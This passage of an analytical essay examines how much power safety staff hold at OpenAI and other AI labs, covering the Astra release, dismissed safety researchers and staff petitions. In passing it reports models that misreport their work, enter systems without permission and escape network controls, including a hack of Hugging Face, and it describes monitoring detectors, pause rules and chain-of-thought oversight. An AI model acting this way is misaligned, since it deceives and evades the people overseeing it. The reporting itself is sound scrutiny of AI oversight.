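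OpenAI's leaders had other reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Altman had already joined Amodei in calling for slower development, and a release would have undercut him. A training run on 20 September had got past OpenAI's network controls, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The model's faults also made it a worse product, because a business that pays for a coding assistant does not want it to misreport its work or enter systems without permission. A stronger test of the safety staff's power would be whether they could hold back a model that customers liked but that endangered other people.

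On 30 November OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may outstrip human abilities. It cited the September pause as a step it took despite losing ground to competitors, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. If its leaders sincerely held this view in September, they agreed with the safety staff, and the decision is little evidence of what happens when the two disagree.

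#### A power to stop a training run

OpenAI has given some staff a narrower power that looks more like a check. Under the monitoring system it described in August, automated detectors monitor its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and alert the safety, security and research teams to any likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

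OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out the company's safeguards from training to release. IT之家 reported that one of them is a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. Staff on duty who suspect a security breach can use it to interrupt an expensive run before they are sure, without first convincing an executive. But the power covers only suspected security breaches, so a researcher who merely thinks a model too dangerous to build cannot invoke it. Leaders could also narrow it later.

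### The case that safety teams mainly lend credibility

A company that warns its own product could be catastrophic has to explain why it should be allowed to continue, and its safety team is a large part of the explanation. Critics argue that the team reassures legislators that experts are watching, and recruits that they can work on powerful AI without being reckless. The company gets these benefits even if the team never stops anything, so it has little reason to give the team the power to do so.

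OpenAI's record fits this argument. The company promised 20% of its computing power to safety when it was seeking trust, then described the promise more loosely when senators asked about it. Less than a year after the announcement, it closed the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. Safety staff advise on releases, but executives choose which of them sit on the advisory group.

Some critics go further and argue that safety research speeds up the AI race. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Dario Amodei, developed a way to train models from human judgements about which of two answers is better, with the aim of making AI follow human intentions. The same method later made ChatGPT pleasant enough to become a mass-market product. Paul Christiano, who also worked on the method, argued in 2023 that companies would have found something similar without safety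 researchers, and that the work was a necessary step towards harder problems. He may be right, but there is no way to test what would have happened without it.

The release of Astra is a more recent example of the same difficulty. OpenAI considered the model Critical, but better safeguards allowed the company to release it. People who think the safeguards are adequate can say that safety staff did their job, while people who doubt them can say that the staff supplied the assurance that let a dangerous release go ahead. They disagree partly about how well the safeguards work, and a rule about who decides cannot settle that.

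### The case for working inside

Safety staff can reduce risk without ever refusing a launch. OpenAI's monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and somebody had to design it and persuade managers to pay for it. (This is unrelated to the 20% once promised to Superalignment.) Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, argued in a January 2025 essay that about ten worried people inside a rushed and fairly careless company could still achieve something useful, provided they chose safeguards that were cheap and barely inconvenienced their colleagues. That is a good reason for such people to take the job, but their influence lasts only while it requires little of leaders.

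Safety teams can also tell leaders things they do not know. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra required somebody to measure how honestly the model reported its work and to compare it with its predecessor. Without those tests, even an executive who wanted a safe model might have released it. Well-meaning leaders therefore need safety staff as much as reckless ones do, though for different reasons.

A written warning can matter long after leaders ignore it. OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and a court or a later board could use such records to establish who knew about a danger. Internal records could, for example, support or refute California's claims about the Hugging Face attack. But the prospect of a lawsuit may lead people to write less down.

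Safety researchers have some power because outsiders can learn about some dangers only from people who have seen them. The 2024 Right to Warn letter depended on its signatories' experience inside AI companies. Leike's resignation drew attention because he had led the team whose treatment he criticised. But a safety researcher who warns the public generally gives up her access, so she can use this power only about once.

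Someone deciding whether to join a safety team has to compare herself with the person who would take the job instead. If that person would be less careful, refusing the offer might make the company more dangerous. The argument is weaker when the company could not easily fill the post, because then refusing would deprive it of both her skill and her reputation. Nearly everyone at the company can make the same argument, including people who do no safety work, and it sets no point at which any of them should leave. The "effectiveness trap" that Thomson described among officials during the Vietnam War worked in much the same way.

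### Who joins and who stays

Even an honest vote of a company's safety staff would misrepresent expert opinion, because hiring and departures shape who is on the staff. People who believe nobody should build the kind of AI the company is developing seldom apply. Those who become most worried after joining often leave first, as Kokotajlo's estimate of departures from OpenAI's long-term safety work suggested.

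Suppose a safety team has 20 members and eight of them would oppose the next release. Over a year, six of those eight resign and the company hires six replacements, one of whom would oppose the release. The team now has three opponents, so opposition has fallen from 40% to 15% although nobody has changed their mind. Executives could then report, truthfully, that a large majority of their safety experts supported the release. If they also appointed the advisory group from this team, it might include none of the three opponents, even if the company chose neither the new hires nor the advisers for their obedience.

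Selection can also bring critics into a company. Anthropic's reputation for caution has attracted people who worry about AI, and several of them criticised the company in September without leaving. People who resign may have more influence elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic to lead similar research, and others have joined outside organisations that test models. But they can no longer raise objections in internal meetings at the companies they left.

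### Evidence that would separate the two views

The most useful evidence would be a record of what happened when safety staff opposed a release that executives still wanted. If the teams mainly lend credibility, we would expect executives to have usually overruled them or avoided asking for their advice.

Counting how often executives accept a safety team's advice could mislead. An advisory group might oppose six releases and have its advice accepted on five, or 83% of the time. But if those five were minor features and the sixth was the year's most important model, the group lost the only dispute that mattered much. The record would need to include the expected cost of each delay, whether leaders had set a launch date before the tests began, and what happened to the objectors afterwards, since people who expect to lose their posts may stop objecting.

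It would also help if a company published how much computing power its safety teams requested and received, and what it counted as safety work. After a reorganisation, an outside reviewer could check whether the tests still took place and whether the people who ran them could still send unfavourable results to the board.

OpenAI already has part of this evidence because its framework requires it to document the advisory group's decisions. Without revealing how any model works, it could publish how many of the group's recommendations executives rejected and how long each accepted objection delayed a release.

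## Are dissenters punished, and can outsiders tell?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff who had criticised the company in public. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The three believe OpenAI dismissed them because they pressed for caution and worked closely with outsiders.

### What the three had been doing

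The fullest public account is a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper on "chain-of-thought" monitoring, and Wang was a co-author. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of bad behaviour. The paper argued that companies should preserve this ability. By the summer of 2026, some AI staff feared that new designs would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

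Balesni wanted the companies to agree not to adopt such designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal along these lines, and Balesni posted a link to it where two dozen colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, could read it. By August he and others at OpenAI had written their own version. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also said OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

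Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt to help it read the logs, so Korbak dealt with him too, partly on OpenAI's messaging system and partly on Signal, an encrypted app. Inside the company, Korbak argued that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure outsiders could not see OpenAI's intellectual property.

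Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, signed the July petition for slower development and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing". None of them hid their opinions. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by Mowshowitz (thezvi), collects some of their recent posts. In one, Balesni identified himself as an OpenAI employee and put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. In another, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

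### The leak inquiry

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was looking for the report's source.

OpenAI was also under pressure over METR's work. A letter of 9 September from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit and released data on only one week of the rogue operation. Korbak had been making a similar complaint from inside the company.

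Later that month security officers called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal messages with him. The officers found that some of the three had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them. Greenblatt denies that he gave The Information anything confidential.

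### Two accounts of the dismissals

The researchers said OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the firing and put none of the reasons in writing. Korbak said the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR, but didn't specify what he had done. A guard then took his badge and walked him out. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. He denied this in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and called the firings "pretextual".

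OpenAI's stated objection to Wang was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She told Hindustan Times she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year before. According to posts quoted by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. She said she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and told the executive immediately.

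On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and three of its safety and advisory bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied being The Information's source or dealing with outsiders except as part of their jobs. They said that OpenAI was making up its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to state clearly how staff may work with external safety groups.

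OpenAI's account has been consistent but general. On 1 October it said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that the company did not dismiss people for raising concerns. In a statement on 9 October, the research leaders said the inquiry had been thorough and had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter. They said that critical debates happened daily at OpenAI, that they had championed the three researchers' work, and that they would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors.

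When asked, OpenAI told KJZZ's NPR reporters that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and not only by contacting an outside evaluation group. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported the company's claim of a "pattern of misconduct". A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox in itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to.

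OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish its findings, since publicly accusing former staff can do them great harm and invite a lawsuit. It is a weaker reason for not telling the people concerned. Balesni had publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns. However, the three can deny only the accusations they know about, so if the investigators found something worse, the letter might not mention it.

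Balesni later mentioned a possible explanation that neither side had offered. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, part of him wished it had been just a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Altman on 29 October, requesting answers by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to oversight bodies. No answer has become public, and neither the board nor the Safety and Security Committee is known to have responded to the researchers. There is also no public record of a lawsuit by the three or of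 an outside inquiry into their dismissal. Democrats take control of the House in January, and its committees could then subpoena the investigation file.

### Gebru, Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed the paper and on what grounds, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also emailed colleagues to criticise the company's treatment of women and minorities. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately and that parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

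Gebru's case is by far the best documented. The newsletter Platformer published her email to the group and a message to staff from Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI. Dean wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached reviewers a day before its deadline. An academic conference published the paper in 2021. These documents narrowed the dispute to whether a conditional offer to leave is a resignation and whether Google's review of the paper was genuine.

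In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner gave his account that June, and Mowshowitz discussed it in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had sent directors a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and that human resources had formally warned him for doing so. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also said he was questioned about his loyalty to the company. OpenAI told *The New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The memo, the brainstorming document and the investigators'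 findings are not public.

Aschenbrenner and Balesni tell similar stories. Each went to directors with a concern, and each says he removed secrets from a document before showing it to outsiders. OpenAI may enforce its information rules hardest against people who bother its leaders. Or safety researchers, who are used to sharing drafts for comment, may keep misjudging what the company considers secret. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI made itself look worse by telling Aschenbrenner exactly why it had dismissed him. A company that drew this lesson would explain less next time, whether or not its reasons were good.

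OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company gave sex discrimination against a male colleague as the reason. She called the allegation "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, partly because she doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. No complaint, finding or dismissal letter is public, so outsiders know less about her case than about any of the others. OpenAI postponed adult mode in March, which suggests that others shared her doubts but doesn't show how she treated her colleague.

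### How a real breach and a retaliatory motive can coexist

A company may find a genuine violation and punish it because the violator is a critic, when it might have overlooked the same conduct in someone its leaders liked. Both sides may then be telling the truth, though people who argue over these cases often assume that one must be lying.

Unequal scrutiny can produce the same result. Suppose 200 employees talk to outsiders on an unapproved app, and 20 of them are outspoken critics. Half of each group, 10 critics and 90 others, have at some time sent something company rules prohibit. After a leak, investigators examine the phones of all 20 critics and of 20 others chosen at random, and the company dismisses everyone it catches. On average, it would dismiss 10 critics and 10 others, all of whom broke the rules. But a critic who broke the rules was certain to lose her job, while anyone else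 who did had about a one in nine chance of losing theirs.

This could have happened without anyone at the company wanting it. If the leak concerned a subject that the critics worked on, investigators had a sensible reason to start with them. At OpenAI, the leaked information was about how far people can monitor Astra's reasoning, which was Balesni's and Korbak's main concern. Both were also in contact with the suspected leaker.

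Working habits can also differ from written rules. In their letter, the three defended Balesni by saying he had acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time", which is not quite the same as saying he followed every written policy. During a hurried investigation with outside partners, staff might all have used whichever app was quickest. The researchers could then be right that they behaved like everyone else, even if OpenAI is right that its policy forbade it.

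Employees sometimes break company rules by looking for proof of retaliation. Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. She may have had no other way to get the evidence. But no company could protect its secrets or its staff's privacy if employees who criticised its leaders were exempt from its rules.

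### Evidence that would help to separate them

The test is whether the company would have dismissed an equally careless employee who had never criticised it. American courts use a version of this test in retaliation cases. Outsiders can seldom apply it because they have little of the relevant evidence.

| Case | Reasons in writing | Timing | Treatment of comparable staff | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
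| Gebru | Yes, and public | Days after her objections | Colleagues published some figures | Google, which did not publish its findings |
| Aschenbrenner | None public | After a warning over his memo to directors | He says that sharing such drafts was normal | OpenAI |
| Beiermeister | None public | While OpenAI was preparing adult mode | Nothing public | No outside investigator known |
| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | None, by their account | A month after the leak | OpenAI questioned others, with unknown results | OpenAI's security team |

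Written reasons are useful because they commit the employer to its case before a public argument starts. If OpenAI had given each of the three researchers a dated letter naming the policy and the act, it could not have added new accusations later, nor could the researchers have left any out. The stated reasons could still be a pretext, but specific reasons are easier to test than vague ones.

In the October case, the dismissals came soon after the three researchers had criticised OpenAI and soon after a damaging leak, so the timing fits both accounts. The date when managers first learned that staff were using Signal would be better evidence. It would point towards retaliation if they had known for months and objected only after the researchers became troublesome, whereas OpenAI's account would be more believable if the security team discovered it in September and acted within days.

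The best evidence is probably how the company treated other staff who did the same thing. Dean had complained that Gebru's paper reached reviewers too late. Colleagues who supported her replied that, according to internal data, reviewers regularly got papers with a day's notice or less. If they were right, Google had enforced a deadline against Gebru that it often ignored. OpenAI could similarly publish, without naming anyone, how many people it questioned about the leak, how many had used unapproved apps with outsiders, and how many of those kept their jobs.

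An investigator independent of the executives could see all this in confidence, but staff would need a safe way to speak. OpenAI hired an outside law firm to examine Altman's conduct after the board dismissed him in 2023, but Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relayed a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to share information with the firm. Even a good investigator might not be able to settle the October case, because some of the messages have been deleted. Deleting them may have been an ordinary security precaution, as Korbak says, but it also destroyed evidence that could have incriminated or cleared him.

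### Resignation in protest

In February 2026 two researchers resigned from AI companies within days of each other, and news reports often grouped them with people whom companies had dismissed. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, posted a resignation letter saying that "the world is in peril" from AI and other crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began to test advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had confided in the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit this.

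Neither said that their employer had forced them out. They chose when to leave and gave their own reasons, and their employers did not accuse them of anything. Their departures are evidence of disagreement, in Hitzig's case with a specific decision, but not of punishment. The same is true of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September. Counting every critic's departure as retaliation would make AI companies look more vindictive than the evidence shows.

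It is not always clear whether a dissenter resigned or was fired, as the dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure from Google shows. A company can also push employees out without firing them, by moving them to dull work or leaving them out of meetings until they quit. Their resignations would look voluntary in the company's records, and the employees might also call them voluntary to avoid trouble with their next employers.

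### Are staff afraid to speak?

A dismissal can discourage many other employees from speaking up, and the three researchers said this was already happening at OpenAI. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues had become "afraid to talk to third parties" and feared raising safety concerns. Wang worried that staff would not tell outside auditors what was really going on. This testimony comes from people with a grievance, who were passing on what others had told them. But frightened employees are unlikely to say so under their own names, so second-hand reports may be the only evidence available.

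Mowshowitz noted that soon after the dismissals, no current OpenAI employee had commented on them. In September, by contrast, several of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic publicly endorsed his concerns after he left. OpenAI's staff may have kept quiet because they were afraid, because they thought the dismissals were justified, or because they felt they didn't know enough to judge. Two former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, did criticise the company publicly, and Sastry wrote that it had a habit of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget.

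There is some evidence that dissent at OpenAI had become more normal before October. The four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024 all did so anonymously, according to the list of signatories in NBC4 Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*. Two years later, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, according to the researchers' letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. The two documents asked for different things, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

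Even if all three had signed the petition, OpenAI would have dismissed fewer than 1% of the signatories. That low rate may not reassure anyone, because the three had been central to the petition, to METR's investigation and to the attempt to agree an industry standard on monitoring. A colleague deciding whether to organise something similar would compare herself with them rather than with the hundreds who had only signed.

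No AI company has published a staff survey that would measure the effect, and general surveys are of little help. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research group, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Those figures cover every kind of workplace and depend on what employees regard as retaliation, and such a large rise in three years suggests that the measure may be unstable. A useful survey would ask a company's staff the same anonymous question several times, so that outsiders could compare the answers from before and after a dismissal.

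One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That had not happened by late October, and the company announced that month that it had run a pilot embedding people from METR and Redwood. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. The auditors therefore still had access, but it is worth less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

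Public cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies punish dissent, because reporters hear mainly about prominent people in open conflict with their employers. Nobody writes about the manager who fixes a faulty test after a quiet conversation, the engineer who drops an objection after a bad performance review, or the researcher who takes a settlement and agrees to keep its terms secret. Outsiders don't know how often companies quietly act on objections or quietly suppress them, so they can't tell whether the public cases make AI companies look harsher or more tolerant than they are.

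## What have employees won by acting together?

A petition has an advantage over a complaint because a company can dismiss three researchers far more easily than 400. Employees also need no official permission to write a petition. A complaint goes through a procedure that the company designed, to people it chose, and often stays secret. With an open letter, employees decide what to ask for and whom to tell.

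Employees' main strength is that the company needs their labour. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this from an employer's side. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He was praising his own strategy and named no examples, but the mechanism is plausible. When ten applicants give the same reason for refusing a job, it is less likely to be a quirk and more likely to reflect a policy that is driving recruits away.

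Acting in large numbers protects ordinary participants better than organisers. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, later said managers had retaliated against them. Google denied this, and both women left in 2019. American law helps only a little. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors and probably doesn't cover a letter whose only subject is danger to the public.

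### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Most Google staff learned of the work early in 2018. About 4,000 of them eventually signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned.

That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Within days Pichai published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. He granted less than the letter had asked for, since he said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

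Staff pressure is easily the best explanation for this result. Google had suffered no accident and faced no new law, and its executives had wanted the work, which could grow to $250 million a year according to forecasts in internal emails. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It cited its new principles, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

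The policy lasted less than seven years. In 2022 Google became one of four companies to share a successor cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. When it dropped the promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, Demis Hassabis and a colleague argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition. The employees of 2018 had won the promises but no say over later changes to them, so they could defend them only by organising again. By 2025 Google had also laid off 12,000 people, which gave its staff less reason to think they were irreplaceable.

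### Seven episodes from 2026

AI staff made demands far more often in 2026, and over a wider range of decisions.

| Episode | What staff wanted | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters on military use, February and April | Limits on military uses, or no classified work | OpenAI tightened a contract, and Google signed one | Public criticism, lost customers |
| "Pacing the frontier" petition, July | Slower development | Leaders endorsed the idea in September | The Hugging Face attack, expected regulation |
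| Jacob Coxon's resignation, September | More caution, and for some a pause | Colleagues at several companies spoke out | The same |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September | Means to hold companies to their safety commitments | No known result | None |
| Greg Brockman's political donation, September | An end to his support | He withheld the second half | Public backlash |
| State AI bills | Support for regulation | OpenAI backed two bills | Political backlash, advancing capabilities |
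| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October | No known staff demand | Anthropic promised a rewrite | Outside critics, the coming election |

The letters about military use had the least success. In February Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed *We Will Not Be Divided*, an open letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same demands. Sam Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, but within hours of the administration's order he announced a deal to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. A few days later OpenAI added an explicit ban on domestic surveillance of Americans. Employees got clearer wording, but not the united refusal they had asked for. Many customers were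 also deleting ChatGPT in protest, so the change in wording cannot be credited to the letter alone.

In April, hundreds of Google employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. News reports the same week said Google had signed an agreement that allowed any lawful government use. The request resembled the one that succeeded in 2018, but fewer people signed it, and Google's executives had just seen the government punish a rival for saying no.

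### Coxon's resignation and the call to slow down

Much of the organising over safety began in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Nine people told The New York Times, as reported in The Irish Times, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had met to discuss what to do. The "pacing the frontier" petition appeared the same month.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He said his decision was mostly "a gradual emotional thing" that incidents such as the Hugging Face attack had hastened. One of his colleagues wrote in an internal message that "Jacob took the group chat public."

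That remark explains why one person's exit had such an effect. Many researchers already shared Coxon's fears and had told each other so privately. They didn't know whether they could say it in public without seeming extreme, or whether anyone would join them. Once he had spoken and kept his colleagues' respect, the risk to the next person fell. Within days, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind each published warnings under their own names. According to The Irish Times, staff at several companies also urged executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

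Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until widely recognised safety standards existed. On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The timing suggests that Coxon and his colleagues hastened both statements. But Amodei may well have begun his 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Both chief executives were also preparing to sell shares to a public that had spent the summer reading about escaped AI agents.

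Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin asked those who remained in their jobs to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, this is voice backed by a threat of exit. The coalition has no known membership list or agreement with an employer, and it is not known to have changed any decision, though it is only a few months old.

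### Did the endorsements change what companies did?

A leader who endorses a staff demand gains immediately, because staff feel heard and outsiders see a company willing to put caution first. In September these endorsements required little sacrifice, because each chief executive favoured slowing down alongside the others, and no one had to go first. They still carried some political risk. President Trump called talk of a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026).

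By 30 November Anthropic had done more than endorse the idea. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of Amodei's second essay, listed the measures:

- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January for its next advanced system. The delay is at least six weeks.
- It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow.
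- It plans to try out a 14-day wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research to improve later models.

These steps take time and skilled labour, so they are more than a gesture, but they fall well short of what Amodei wants the law to require. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic's own trial is at most a quarter as long. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

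It is unclear how much credit staff should get for this. Amodei ruled out a security incident as the reason for the delay, and no public account traces the delay to the petition. Expected regulation is an obvious alternative explanation. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, and Stanton (2026) reported a view that voters had used the elections to show they were "unhappy about AI" in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A company that expects new rules has reason to adopt mild versions early and to help write the rest.

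Restraint can also be good for business. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, noted that Anthropic's shares rose 5% the day the essay was published, after an unsteady first week of trading. One day's rise does not show that investors liked the delay. But if Amodei is right that recruits choose Anthropic for its caution, every visible act of caution helps it hire, and a measure that slows the company down can also improve its standing.

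Judging by the sequence of events, I am more confident that staff influenced the timing and vocabulary of the September statements than that they brought about the measures that followed.

### A cancelled donation and two state bills

Employees' clearest recent victory concerns a political donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. They gave half. In late September Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give the rest because the group had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

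*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages. According to the summary in Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), employees warned in those messages that the donations were harming OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic. This is unusually good evidence of staff influence because the demand was specific, employees made it before the decision, and Brockman explained himself to them. Outside critics had attacked the donation too, but he could have ignored them more easily than the people he worked with.

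Still, the victory was small. OpenAI has said the donation was personal, so the company gave up nothing, and Brockman kept $25 million but had already given the first half. Three weeks later, Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races.

OpenAI's support for AI bills in Illinois and California matters more, because laws bind the company, but it is less clear that staff deserve the credit. Employees say they pushed for the change, while OpenAI says its view of the technology drove it. Some evidence for the employees' account comes from a source close to the Trump administration, who complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. That person had no reason to flatter the staff, though blaming them may have been a convenient way to criticise the company.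 A White House official, however, told Curi that OpenAI had been an incredible partner. Curi also reported that OpenAI backed the California bill only at the last moment. If the bill was going to pass anyway, the company gave up little by endorsing it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's retreat over its draft federal bill looks at first like another success for staff. *Politico* published the leaked text on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk that met the threshold for deaths or damage in California's SB 53. The risk also had to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and only the Commerce Department could ask a court to act. Wiblin added that any order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its whole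 case again.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, gave the company's side. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. But he said the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not limit regulation at either the state or the federal level. He promised to revise the language on state law.

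By 30 November Amodei had gone further than that promise, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed and for a power to block training or release when a model's safeguards are inadequate for its abilities.

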